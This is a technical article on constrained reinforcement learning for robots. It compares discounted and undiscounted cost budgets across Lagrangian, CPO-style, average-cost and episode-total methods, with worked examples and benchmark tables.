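Costs that depend on earlier choices can break the assumption. Suppose a robot must take one of two routes at the start of an episode, and both earn the same reward. Route A has a cost of 1 on each of 40 steps from step 500. Route B has a cost of 1 on each of the first five steps. The budget is 25, so B is acceptable and A is not. With γ = 0.99, their discounted costs are

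A: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰)/0.01 ≈ 0.22,

B: (1 − 0.99⁵)/0.01 ≈ 4.90.

For any positive λ, route A looks better by 4.68λ. The robot takes A, whose episode cost of 40 exceeds the budget by 15, so λ rises. This makes A look even better, so the robot takes it again. λ rises without end, and the robot never chooses B.

The example violates the assumption of Theorem 2. Let q be the probability that the robot takes route A. Its average episode cost is 5 + 35q, which is within the budget as long as q is at most 0.57. Its discounted cost is 4.90 − 4.68q, which has its only local minimum at q = 1, where the average episode cost is 40 and exceeds the budget.

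A higher discount factor would solve this particular case. The two routes have equal discounted cost at a γ of about 0.996, and above that B has the lower discounted cost. A longer delay would require an even higher γ.

The failure can also occur when the rewards are unequal. If B earns 10 units more than A, the robot prefers B while λ is below 10/4.68, or about 2.1. Its episode cost is then 5, which is within the budget, so λ falls to zero and the robot continues to choose B. But if λ is above 2.1 when the robot learns the two routes, it prefers A, and the violations push λ further up. Whether the robot ends up safe therefore depends on how high λ rose earlier in training, when the robot was unskilled and probably hit many hazards.

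The outcome changes again if the robot can also stay at home, with no reward and no cost. Suppose each route earns 10. Staying at home is now the only local minimum of the discounted cost, so the assumption of Theorem 2 holds. Route A remains worthwhile until λ reaches 10/0.22, or about 46. Above that, the robot stays at home and λ falls again. If training settles, it settles on a mixture with route A in 62.5 per cent of episodes, for an average cost of 0.625 × 40 = 25 and an average reward of 6.25. The constraint holds on average, as the theorem guarantees, but the robot does its job less often and less safely than if it always took route B, which earns 10 at a cost of 5. If λ instead keeps cycling around 46, the finished policy depends on when training stops and may take route A every time.

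In practice, the hybrid's failure is easier to notice than that of a purely discounted constraint. When the hybrid fails as in the original example, λ climbs steadily and the measured episode cost stays above the limit, so the training curves show the problem. With a discounted limit, λ can settle at a stable value while the episode cost is ten times too high.

### What the software does

OmniSafe's Lagrangian version of PPO uses the hybrid. In each round it takes the average cost of finished episodes, updates λ according to the difference between that average and the cost limit, and then updates the policy. An episode's cost is the undiscounted sum of the original costs, before any normalisation. The limit of 25 in OmniSafe's benchmark results is therefore a limit on undiscounted cost.

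The cost critic estimates discounted cost, while the budget is undiscounted. OmniSafe's on-policy buffer, which prepares the data for each update, computes the reward and cost advantages with the same discount factor. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation lists a separate discount for cost, but the buffer accepts only one, so a user who changes the cost discount should check that the critic uses it. The documentation also uses the same symbol for cost in the policy objective and in the λ update, which makes it easy to miss that only the first is discounted.

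In this buffer, discounting runs from the step at which the robot acts, with no extra reduction for steps late in the episode, so the hybrid handles a crowded hall at step 400 well but not a decision at step 0 whose costs begin at step 500. The usual way of estimating advantages makes distant costs even harder to trace, because it sums the critic's prediction errors over the following steps with weights that are multiplied by γ times a smoothing parameter at each step. At the common values of 0.99 and 0.95, these weights halve about every 11 steps. A cost 500 steps away therefore affects the original action's estimated advantage almost entirely through the critic's predictions. In the two-route example, the critic would have to predict a difference of 0.22 to register that route A has any cost.

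OmniSafe also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, giving (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ). This prevents enormous updates when λ is very high. But as λ grows, the expression approaches −A_C, so the policy ends up minimising discounted cost alone, and Theorem 2 has to assume that this minimum is safe. Users can also set an upper bound on λ. In the two-route example, λ would then level off at the bound while the robot kept exceeding the budget, so users would no longer see λ keep rising, which is the most visible warning sign.

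Another difference makes training more cautious. When an episode ends because time has run out, OmniSafe's training targets include the critic's estimate of the cost that would have followed. Suppose a robot enters a hazard at step 990 of 1,000 and would need 50 steps to cross it. The evaluation counts ten unsafe steps, which have a discounted cost of 9.6 from the moment of entry. A critic trained on these targets estimates about 39.5, because it includes the 40 steps that never happen.

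A second library follows the same pattern. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* shows a program that passes a measured episode cost of 50 to the λ update and then applies λ to the cost advantage. The listed discount factor is 0.99.

Other implementations discount costs both in the gradient and when checking the budget. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, update their multiplier with the average of Σ γᵗcₜ over episodes, using a cost discount of 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps on their speed-limit tasks. Their reported costs seem to be discounted as well. A simulated cheetah earned a reward of 1,612, roughly the sum of its forward speeds minus a penalty for effort. Its cost is also the sum of its speeds, but the reported figure is 152. A steady speed of about 1.5 would give that figure with discounting and about 1,500 without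 it. If so, training and evaluation agree, but a limit copied from this program into OmniSafe would be about ten times stricter for a cost spread evenly over the episode.

### Rescaling the budget for off-policy methods

An off-policy algorithm learns from stored experience, much of it collected by older versions of the policy, so totals from old episodes do not measure the current policy's cost. Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO), by Liu and colleagues, therefore applies its limit directly to the critic's estimates and converts the episode budget into discounted units with the rescaling formula given earlier. The converted budget also sets the multipliers of the off-policy algorithms that CVPO is compared with.

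CVPO updates the policy in two stages. It draws a batch of stored states, samples several actions in each, and looks up the critics' estimates of their future reward and cost. It then solves a small convex optimisation problem for λ and for a second multiplier that keeps the new behaviour close to the old. The solution gives each action a weight proportional to its old probability times

exp((Q_R − λQ_C)/η),

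where Q_R and Q_C are the critics' estimates and η is here the second multiplier. In the other stage, the neural network learns to imitate these weighted actions. No measured episode cost enters the calculation.

This avoids much of the weakness of a rescaled budget because the stored states come from every part of the episode. Vₜ is the expected discounted cost from step t onwards, and by the earlier identity, holding its average over the episode to 2.5 limits the episode cost to at most 25 + 0.99V₀. The robot that is unsafe at every step from 400 on meets the rescaled limit at the start of the episode, but its average Vₜ is about 60, 24 times that limit.

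The argument depends on the stored states resembling those the current policy visits and on the critic being accurate, and neither is certain. It may still help explain why CVPO usually stayed below its target in tests that counted undiscounted cost. Liu and colleagues offer the related explanation that solving for a batch of individual states gives stricter control than constraining the average.

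The other off-policy algorithms in that comparison met the limit less reliably than the on-policy ones, which learn only from fresh episodes. Measured episode costs can't be singled out as the reason, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Liu and colleagues point to the difficulty of estimating costs accurately from old data.

### Results on torque limits

Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with a limit of 25 per cent on average torque, using PPO with γ = 0.99 and training for one million steps. The next table compares RCPO's final values with those of PPO without a penalty.

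| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Reward, no penalty | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94 | 24.0% | 73 |
| Walker | 24.6% | 3,364 | 25.2% | 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,611 | 26.0% | 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617 | 24.3% | 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% | 2,990 | 26.7% | 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313 | 15.2% | 1,032 |

Three robots finished within the limit and three slightly above it, results that Tessler and colleagues describe as feasible or nearly so. The walker was already within the limit without a penalty, and with RCPO it used slightly more torque and earned less than a fifth of the reward it had earned without the penalty.

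The results support adjusting λ more strongly than they support RCPO on any one robot, because no single fixed λ suited both the swimmer and the half-cheetah. A fixed λ of 0.1 left the swimmer at 32.8 per cent torque, well over the limit, but held the half-cheetah to 13.9 per cent and wiped out its reward.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, and they provide little evidence about delayed penalties. The robot is penalized for torque at the step where it applies it, so the gradient of the discounted penalty points in roughly the right direction throughout. A fair test of the assumption in Theorem 2 would need a task in which early choices with small penalties lead to later choices with large ones.

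The paper's other experiment shows why researchers want a discounted critic. A rover had to cross a grid, and shorter paths passed more rocks. The constraint limited the probability of a crash to 1 per cent in one version and 50 per cent in another. In both, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a method that optimised the original Lagrangian from complete runs.

### What happens without the discount

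Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SaFormer*, ran a related comparison in offline learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. The cost was the total torque on the joints of a simulated half-cheetah robot. They argue that a limit on motor wear should not discount later steps, since torque wears a motor as much in the last step as in the first.

SaFormer avoids the Bellman recursion. It treats a run as a sequence, as a language model treats text, and predicts actions from the recent past, the cost limit and the remaining budget. A separate network learns to predict the remaining cost directly from the summed costs in the recorded runs. At each step, SaFormer generates several actions, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, and takes the one with the highest target reward.

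The comparison included two methods that do use the recursion. BCQ-L adds a Lagrange multiplier to the offline algorithm BCQ, and CPQ penalises unsafe actions in its value estimates. A Decision Transformer, a sequence model with no cost constraint, served as a reference. The table gives the average cost on three sets of recorded runs.

| Recorded runs | γ for cost | Limit | Unconstrained | BCQ-L | CPQ | SaFormer |
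|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.99 | 400 | 441.9 | 421.7 | 400.8 | 398.9 |
| Medium, replay | 0.99 | 400 | 436.2 | 417.9 | 409.6 | 397.4 |
| Medium and expert | 0.99 | 400 | 429.8 | 425.1 | 393.9 | 395.2 |
| Medium | 1 | 4,490 | 4,532 | 4,530 | 4,548 | 4,487 |
| Medium, replay | 1 | 4,300 | 4,449 | 4,444 | 4,408 | 4,290 |
| Medium and expert | 1 | 4,300 | 4,479 | 4,469 | 4,370 | 4,297 |

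Without discounting, BCQ-L and CPQ exceeded every limit. Zhang and colleagues report that both became extremely unstable and attribute this to Q-learning, the family of recursive value estimates that both methods use. But BCQ-L had already exceeded all three discounted limits, so the missing discount can't be the only cause of its failure.

The size of the excess is also easy to misread, because the undiscounted limit required a much smaller reduction from the unconstrained cost than the discounted one did. On the medium runs, BCQ-L was 5.4 per cent over the discounted limit and only 0.9 per cent over the undiscounted one, but it achieved about half of the required reduction with discounting and about a twentieth without it. CPQ achieved nearly all of the required reduction with discounting, but without it, its cost was above the unconstrained one. Both methods did worse relative to the undiscounted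 limits, even though these required smaller reductions.

This comparison does not test the hybrid, because the baselines changed the discount in their critics along with the limit, and a hybrid would have kept the critic's γ at 0.99. It does show the instability that the hybrid is meant to avoid, but it covers only two baselines on one simulated robot, so it cannot show that every undiscounted critic is unstable.

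SaFormer's success depended heavily on its safety check, a network that discards costly actions. Without it, SaFormer exceeded the limit in 55.6 per cent of the cases tested. SaFormer also could not go far beyond its data. On the replay runs, its average cost was 4,203 under a limit of 3,928, and it needed further training with 200 newly collected runs to meet that limit.

The unconstrained results also contain a small real example of the mismatch. Half-cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so the rescaling formula turns the undiscounted limits of 4,490 and 4,300 into discounted limits of about 449 and 430. The Decision Transformer would have met both discounted limits, with discounted costs of 441.9 on the medium runs and 429.8 on the medium and expert runs, but its undiscounted costs of 4,532 and 4,479 exceeded the original limits. Torque on this task is spread almost evenly over the episode,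 but it was slightly lower near the start. The limits were so close to ordinary behaviour that a difference of a few per cent changed whether the agent met them.

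## Algorithms that train on episode totals or long-run averages

The simplest repair would be to set γ to one in the cost critic, but undiscounted values depend on the time left. A critic without time as an input would have to learn a single compromise value for a state, whether 900 steps remain or 10. In a task that never ends, no finite V satisfies V(s) = E[c + V(s′)] if the robot keeps incurring cost.

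Estimates also get noisier without discounting. Suppose the costs of different steps vary independently, each with variance v. The plain sum over 1,000 steps then has a variance of 1,000v, while the discounted sum at γ = 0.99 has a variance of about 50v. An algorithm using the plain sum would need about 20 times as many complete runs to detect the immediate effect of one action equally well. Algorithms that drop discounting therefore change more than the value of γ. They adapt a discounted method and keep its workings and weaknesses.

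### Constrained Policy Optimization

That method is CPO, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced. It tries to keep the policy within the budget after every update, so it has to predict a new policy's cost before running it. An exact formula exists:

C(π′) − C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ).

Here π is the old policy, π′ is the new one, and A_C is the cost advantage relative to the old policy. The average is over the new policy's states and actions, with early states weighted more. Since the new policy has not run yet, CPO instead uses the states that the old policy visited.

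For example, suppose the old policy enters a corridor in 10 per cent of episodes and takes 10 unsafe steps there on average, so its expected cost is 1. The new policy enters in 20 per cent of episodes and chooses a route with 20 unsafe steps. Ignoring discounting, CPO adds 1 for the extra entries, at the old cost of 10 each, and 1 for the worse route, at the old entry rate. It predicts a cost of 3, but the real cost is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The prediction omits the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 10 = 1. Halving both changes would cut this error to a quarter, so CPO makes small policy updates.

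Each round of training goes as follows.

1. The robot runs the current policy, and the program records states, rewards and costs.
2. The program estimates the reward and cost advantages.
3. It finds the update with the highest predicted reward, subject to a predicted cost within the budget and a limit δ on how far the policy moves.
4. It shrinks the update, if necessary, until the sampled estimates satisfy both limits.
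5. If no permitted update satisfies the budget, it takes a step that only reduces cost.

CPO computes the Lagrange multiplier afresh in each round, so it does not have to wait for λ to rise after a violation.

The distance limit δ applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones, averaged over visited states. If an update solves the problem in step 3 exactly, then

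C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. If the new actions in some state lead to an average of 0.5 more discounted cost than the old behaviour, ε is at least 0.5. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up cost over time, and the other arises because each changed action alters which states follow.

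For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the slack is 0.1414 × 0.99 × ε/0.0001, or about 1,400ε. With ε at 0.5, the bound allows an excess of 700, although discounted cost can't exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound for these values. The prediction is wrong only because the two policies visit different states, and even if they visit entirely different ones, the excess is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however large the update.

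| γ | Slack in CPO's bound, δ = 0.01 | Slack from the cruder argument | Largest possible discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 54ε | 40ε | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1,400ε | 200ε | 100 |
| 0.999 | 141,000ε | 2,000ε | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.99, CPO's bound improves on the cruder one only when δ is below about 0.0002. CPO's bound is therefore more useful for explaining why small steps help than for guaranteeing safety at ordinary settings.

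In practice CPO did far better than its worst case. On tasks where simulated robots ran in circles or collected apples among bombs, it brought cost close to the limit and held it there, while a method with a gradually adjusted multiplier often over- or undercorrected. Most of the plotted curves show a padded cost that the algorithm used in training, so they are good evidence that CPO enforces its training constraint, which is still a discounted one.

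*CSPO*, a recent first-order method, addresses a different weakness, the delay before λ responds to a violation. It keeps the discounted constraint but raises the penalty on cost as soon as the predicted cost exceeds the budget. The added penalty is proportional to the excess divided by the square of the constraint's steepness, which is how sharply cost changes with the policy's parameters. If the excess is 10 and the proportionality factor is 1, a steepness of 5 adds 10/25 = 0.4 to λ, and a steepness of 1 adds 10. This should speed up recovery where small updates barely change the cost and avoid overshooting where they change it a lot.

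### Errors in the cost critic

The bound for CPO assumes exact advantages, but the program has to estimate them with a critic. An identity in the appendix of *Constrained Policy Optimization* shows how the critic's errors add up. For any critic V,

true discounted cost = V at the start + (average one-step error)/(1 − γ),

where the one-step error is c + γV(s′) − V(s). If this error averages 0.01, the critic underestimates the true cost by 1 at γ = 0.99 and by 10 at γ = 0.999.

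Part of that growth is only a change of units. In an endless task, the discounted budget for 0.025 unsafe steps per step also grows, from 2.5 to 25, so the error is 40 per cent of the budget in both cases. The real difficulty is that a high γ makes a given one-step accuracy harder to reach. Zhang and Ross give a formula, again from Blackwell, that explains why. As γ approaches one,

V(s) ≈ (average cost per step)/(1 − γ) + V̄(s),

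where V̄(s) is the extra cost, relative to the long-run average, that follows from starting in s. With an average cost of 0.025, the first term is 2.5 at γ = 0.99 and 250 at γ = 0.9999. It is the same in every state, so it is irrelevant to the choice of action. The differences that do matter stay about the same size, and the critic has to find them inside ever larger numbers.

Errors need not cancel out, either. Off-policy methods often use the critic's estimates to help choose the action used in the training target. When λ is high, these methods favour actions with a low estimated cost, including those the critic has underestimated by chance. Suppose two actions have the same true cost and each estimate is independently 0.2 per cent too high or too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is then 0.1 per cent too low on average.

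That small bias repeats at every step of the recursion and works like extra discounting, because the target becomes c + γ × 0.999 × V. If the robot's expected cost is 0.1 per step, the true discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 10 and the critic settles at 9.1. At γ = 0.999, the true value is 100 and the critic settles at 50. This calculation assumes that the errors stay proportional to the values and never average out, so it shows how the bias can grow but doesn't estimate its size in real programs. Underestimation is dangerous for a method that checks its budget against the critic. The hybrid methods of the previous section avoid this problem by checking measured episode costs, but a biased critic can still steer their policy updates in the wrong direction.

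### Limits on the long-run average

The formula for V(s) also suggests a solution, which is to remove the large constant and learn only V̄. The recursion becomes

V̄(s) = E[c − C̄ + V̄(s′)],

where C̄ is the average cost per step. It has no discount factor, and its solution stays finite. Zhang and Ross use the reward version of it in ATRPO, which adapts a standard trust-region algorithm, the unconstrained relative of CPO. The program estimates the average from each batch of experience and subtracts it from every step, both in the critic's targets and in the advantages. Setting γ to one in the standard algorithm would omit this subtraction.

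Their bound needs some way to limit drift without a discount factor, and uses the speed at which the process mixes, meaning how quickly it forgets where it started. They measure this with Kemeny's constant κ. Pick a target state at random, in proportion to how often the robot visits each state in the long run. Then κ is the expected number of steps to reach it, which turns out to be the same from every starting state. Applied to cost, their result limits the average cost per step after an update to

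C̄(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)(κ − 1)ε,

with d now a per-step budget and ε defined by average-cost advantages. Multiplying CPO's slack by 1 − γ to express it per step gives √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ). The new bound therefore replaces γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, with κ − 1. Tessler and colleagues had written that methods like CPO can't handle limits on average cost, and Zhang and Ross point out that this bound makes it possible.

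A robot that moves between two rooms shows why mixing matters. At each step it leaves its current room with probability 0.01, so it spends half of its time in each. Under a new policy, 1 per cent of the time it is in the first room, it uses an exit that always works. The probability of leaving that room rises to 0.0199, and the robot now spends about 67 per cent of its time in the second room. If every step in the second room has a cost of 1, the average cost rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Averaged over both rooms, the action probabilities have changed by 0.005. The largest κ for any policy in this example is 51, so the theoretical limit on the shift in the share of time is (51 − 1) × 0.005 = 0.25, compared with an actual shift of 0.17.

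The bound stays finite without discounting, but it can be very weak in large problems because Kemeny's constant, κ, is always more than half the number of states, even if the process mixes instantly. At δ = 0.01, the bound beats the crude argument about entirely different states only if κ is below about 15, which requires fewer than 30 states. Zhang and Ross also derive a version with another constant, which equals 1 when the next state doesn't depend on the current one, however many states there are. That version is more promising for large problems, but its constant is hard to compute for a simulated robot with continuous states.

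In runs of up to 1,000 steps on a humanoid running task, ATRPO earned 50.1 per cent more reward than the discounted algorithm with its best discount factor, 0.95. In runs of up to 10,000 steps, it earned 913 per cent more. ATRPO's humanoid finished all ten of the long runs without falling, while the discounted algorithm's fell after a median of about 450 steps. On the simpler half-cheetah task, the discounted algorithm did as well as ATRPO when its discount factor was well chosen. These results show that average-based training can greatly improve long-run behaviour, but the experiments did not test whether it keeps cost within a budget.

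A limit on the long-run average cost per step is suitable when the agent is judged by unsafe steps per hour of continuous operation. For fixed episodes of 1,000 steps, it is also equivalent to a limit on average episode cost if the program treats the episodes as one endless run and includes the clock in the state. However, the clock makes the process periodic, which the theory does not cover. If the agent can influence the length of an episode, the two limits are no longer equivalent, because the agent can meet the per-step limit by adding safe steps instead of avoiding unsafe ones. For example, a robot that takes 2,000 steps and is unsafe in 50 of them meets the limit of 0.025 per step, but its episode cost is twice the budget of 25.

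The main version of the theory also assumes that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy. Permanent damage violates this assumption. Zhang and Ross worked around falls by applying a penalty of 100 and restarting the robot from a random state. This restart is harmless in a simulator, but in the real world the fall may be what the constraint is supposed to prevent.

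### ACPO

*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) combines the average-cost critic with CPO's constrained update. Each update maximises the predicted average reward while keeping the predicted average cost within the budget and staying within the usual limit δ. When no permitted update satisfies the budget, ACPO's recovery step can reduce the reward as well as the cost, on the theory that unsafe behaviour earns the reward. A setting t controls the mix of the two reductions. The best results came from t = 0.75 and t = 1, and t = 1 is CPO's original recovery step, so reducing the reward as well seems to matter little.

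ACPO's theory replaces κ − 1 in Zhang and Ross's bound with a smaller constant based on a square root, but the resulting bound fails in the two-room example. The new constant there is √50, or about 7.1, which would limit the shift in the robot's time to 7.1 × 0.005 = 0.035. The real shift is almost five times as large. ACPO's published limit on constraint violations relies on this bound, so it doesn't hold as stated. For an update from a policy within the budget, Zhang and Ross's constant could be used instead, giving a weaker guarantee. The algorithm doesn't use the constant, so its experimental results are unaffected.

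In those experiments, Agnihotri and colleagues trained the discounted algorithms at γ = 0.999 and judged every algorithm by its averages over 1,000-step runs. On a task where a simple point robot gathers objects, ACPO earned 52.5 per cent more reward than CPO and 36.1 per cent more than PCPO, a close variant of CPO, with no more violations. With a four-legged robot, it earned 41.1 per cent more than CPO and 61.5 per cent more than PCPO, and stayed within the limit. On two traffic-control tasks it exceeded the limit more often, though Agnihotri and colleagues still rank it above the alternatives there.

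These percentages overstate the case for the average criterion. ATRPO with a Lagrange multiplier also trained on averages, but on the harder tasks it earned among the lowest rewards and still broke the constraint. Part of ACPO's success must therefore come from something else, perhaps its constrained update. Setting γ = 0.999 reduces the mismatch with the evaluation criterion, but it may also have hurt the discounted methods' performance. Zhang and Ross's discounted algorithm had done best at 0.95 or 0.99, depending on the robot. Tuning γ for each discounted method would have made the comparison fairer.

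### Limits on the episode total

Most benchmarks judge the average episode cost, and an algorithm can aim at that directly. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, start from a formula for the difference between two policies over an episode of H steps. For cost, it is

C(π′) − C(π) = E[A₁(s₁, a₁)] + E[A₂(s₂, a₂)] + … + E[A_H(s_H, a_H)].

Each Aₕ is the undiscounted cost advantage at step h relative to the old policy, and the averages again use states and actions from the new policy. The formula can be derived by switching policies one step at a time. Following the new policy for the first step and the old policy afterwards changes the cost by the first term. Switching the second step as well adds the second term, and so on to the end of the episode.

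There is no factor of 1/(1 − γ). In the running example, the sum has 1,000 terms, whereas CPO multiplies the average advantage by 100. A hand-adapted version of CPO that compares measured episode cost with the budget of 25 but keeps the factor of 100 would predict only about a tenth of an update's effect on episode cost, even if costs follow soon after the actions that cause them.

The best policy now depends on the time left. Suppose a shortcut has 5 unsafe steps and takes the robot to a place where it earns 1 extra unit of reward in every remaining step. At λ = 20, the 5 unsafe steps are penalized by 100 units of reward, so the robot should take the shortcut only while more than about 100 steps remain. A policy that depends only on the robot's position can't follow that rule. e-COP therefore uses a separate set of policy parameters for every step. It updates these sets from the last step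 to the first, initializing each with the parameters for the step after it. This requires more parameters and leaves less data for each set, since an episode provides only one example of each step.

Like CPO, e-COP has to use the old policy's states in place of the new policy's, so its prediction is inexact even though the formula is exact. If δ = 0.01 applied separately at every step, the new policy could, in the worst case, be in entirely different states from the old one after 15 steps. Removing the discount factor gives the algorithm the right constraint but does not make its predictions more reliable.

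e-COP also changes the penalty. An ordinary one-sided penalty does nothing until the predicted cost exceeds the budget and then acts abruptly, which makes training volatile near the limit. e-COP adds a damped term,

(β/2)[max(0, x + λ/β)² − (λ/β)²],

where x is the predicted cost minus the budget and β controls the damping. Its price per additional unit of cost is βx + λ, or zero if that is negative. With a budget of 25, λ = 10 and β = 5, the price is zero up to a cost of 23, then 5 at 24, 10 at 25 and 20 at 27. The agent thus starts to slow down before it reaches the limit. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one when λ and β are large enough. Since nobody knows in advance how large that is, the program raises β during training. On a task with a four-legged robot and a limit of 20, starting at β = 10 and raising it gave a reward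 of 65.2 and a cost of 19.2, compared with 53.2 and 20.6 for a fixed β.

### Results against discounted methods

The main comparison used episodes of 200 steps and five training runs per algorithm. Each rival algorithm used its best discount factor. The next table gives average episode costs and rewards on the seven tasks with one constraint. Its last column shows the highest reward among rivals whose average cost was within the limit.

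| Task | Limit | Cost, e-COP | Cost, CPO | Reward, e-COP | Reward, best rival within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 20 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 1,652.5 | 1,734.1 |
| Point robot, circle | 10 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 110.5 | 89.1 |
| Ant robot, circle | 10 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 198.6 | 182.6 |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 25 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
| Ant robot, reach a goal | 25 | 24.2 | 35.1 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
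| Traffic lights | 75 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 258.1 | 276.3 |
| Traffic bottleneck | 50 | 49.7 | 54.3 | 345.1 | 298.3 |

e-COP's average cost was within the limit on every task, including an eighth with two constraints. CPO was clearly over it on both goal-reaching tasks, by 33 and 40 per cent. e-COP did not always earn the most, though. On three of the seven tasks, a discounted rival within the limit had a higher reward. The averages are also quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 24.2 ± 8.4 for e-COP's cost on the ant's goal-reaching task and 71.3 ± 26.9 on the traffic lights.

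These results are hard to attribute to the missing discount factor. Most of the other discounted methods ended near or below the limits, so discounting alone can't explain CPO's failures. The episodes were also short, which kept the mismatch mild. At γ = 0.99, the last of 200 steps still has a weight of 0.135, compared with 0.00004 for the last of 1,000. e-COP also differs from the other methods in its penalty and its use of time-dependent policies. A direct test would use long episodes with late costs and run one algorithm twice, changing only how it adds up cost.

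The evidence for both ACPO and e-COP comes from their own developers. Agnihotri's dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), covers both algorithms and extends constrained optimisation to language models, where training maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. Of the two, e-COP's constraint better matches robots judged by average episode cost, and ACPO suits machines that run continuously.

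## Per-step limits and whole-episode budgets

An algorithm that counts the whole episode without discounting can still train on the wrong constraint, because a limit on the total does not limit any one step. Whether that matters depends on the kind of harm. Careful steps before or after a collision with a person do not make up for it, so collisions call for a limit at each step. So does overheating, since a motor burns out if it is too hot at one moment, however cool it was on average. Wear, radiation exposure and energy use add up over the episode, so a limit on the total suits them. It matters little, for example, when a battery loses its charge. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction. It treats fuel and total exposure as budgets that an agent uses up, but treats excessive force on a walking robot's foot as a sign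 that its current gait is poor.

A per-step limit on motor temperature also controls accumulated heat, because heat from earlier steps is still in the motor and counts toward its current temperature. Most costs leave no such trace in the state, so an agent can meet a per-step limit on them at every step and still exceed the budget for the whole episode.

### How a policy can satisfy one and violate the other

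Holding the expected cost of every step to 0.025 keeps the average cost of a 1,000-step episode within 25, but the reverse does not hold. A robot that is safe for 975 steps and certain to incur a cost of 1 in each of the other 25 meets the budget, but its expected cost in those 25 steps is 40 times the per-step limit. Training to maximize reward within the budget can produce such a robot. If unsafe steps earn 3 units of reward each at a busy crossing and 1 elsewhere, the best policy within the budget takes all 25 unsafe steps at the crossing. If a single step can cost more than 1, the harm can be concentrated further. For example, a budget of 25 on contact force allows either 25 light touches or one blow 25 times as hard.

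A limit on the expected cost of each step doesn't fully prevent this, because it averages over episodes. Suppose the robot divides each episode into 40 blocks of 25 steps, picks one block at random and acts unsafely throughout it. The expected cost of every step is 1/40 = 0.025, so the robot meets the limit, although every episode contains 25 unsafe steps in a row.

A hard cap, cₜ ≤ 0.025 in every run, does rule this out. But when the cost of a step is either 0 or 1, this cap forbids every violation, as would a cap of 0.5 or 0.99. The robot then avoids every unsafe step, even if the judge would have accepted 25. If the only route to the goal crosses a hazard for three steps, the robot never reaches the goal.

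With graded costs, a hard cap can also be too loose. Suppose the cost measures strain on a joint from 0 to 1, and engineers cap it at 0.1 because the joint cannot break below that. A robot that stays at 0.1 for all 1,000 steps of an episode obeys the cap, but its total cost is 100, four times the budget of 25. Lowering the cap to 0.025 again guarantees that the robot stays within the budget, but it also forbids a robot that otherwise rests from making a single lift at 0.2.

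### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

One solution is to give every cost the kind of trace that heat leaves in a motor. The program keeps a number zₜ, the budget left before step t, and shows it to the policy along with the ordinary state. It starts at z₀ = d and changes after each step to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, works this way. When γ = 1, the update is plain subtraction. When γ is below 1, the update also divides by γ, because later costs carry less weight and the same allowance covers more of them.

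Wachi and colleagues use this variable to turn a budget that must hold in every run into a series of per-step limits:

P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 if and only if P(cₜ ≤ zₜ) = 1 for every t.

The proof requires that costs are never negative, so that z stays negative once it falls below zero. The limits change from step to step, and they differ between runs because each run uses its budget differently.

No rule based only on the current state and action can be equivalent to a whole-episode budget. An appendix to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves this with a budget of 1 and two opening actions that lead to the same state, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 1. A further action in that state has a cost of 1, so it stays within the budget after the zero-cost opening but exceeds it after the other. A rule that ignores past costs has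 to treat both cases alike.

When costs are random, an agent that knows its remaining budget can do much more within the same limit. Suppose a robot has 40 chances to cross a road in each run, each crossing has a 10% chance of costing 20 and otherwise costs nothing, and the total cost of every run must stay within 25. If the robot doesn't track its total cost, it can commit to only one crossing, since two could cost 40. If it keeps track, it can cross until the first bad outcome and then stop. It then makes 9.9 crossings on average, at an average cost of 19.7. If only the average cost had to stay within 25, the robot could make 12.5 crossings on average.

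Tracking does not fix a discounted limit, however. With γ = 0.99 and the rescaled budget of 2.5, z grows by about 1 per cent in every safe step. After 368 safe steps it exceeds 100, the discounted cost of being unsafe for ever, so the limit no longer restricts the agent. If the judge counts the whole episode, the program should start z at 25 and update it with γ = 1. It can still discount rewards, because z needs no critic. But the reward critic then also discounts the penalty for overspending, so the agent may still take an early action that makes harm unavoidable much later.

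### Penalties for overspending

Even a robot that is shown its budget has to be trained not to exceed it. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, describes Sauté RL as replacing the reward with minus infinity once the accumulated cost exceeds the budget. In practice, the penalty has to be finite, and with any finite penalty the robot will still accept some risk. If a manoeuvre earns 10 extra units of reward and has a 0.001 probability of exceeding the budget, the robot will give it up only if the penalty is above 10,000.

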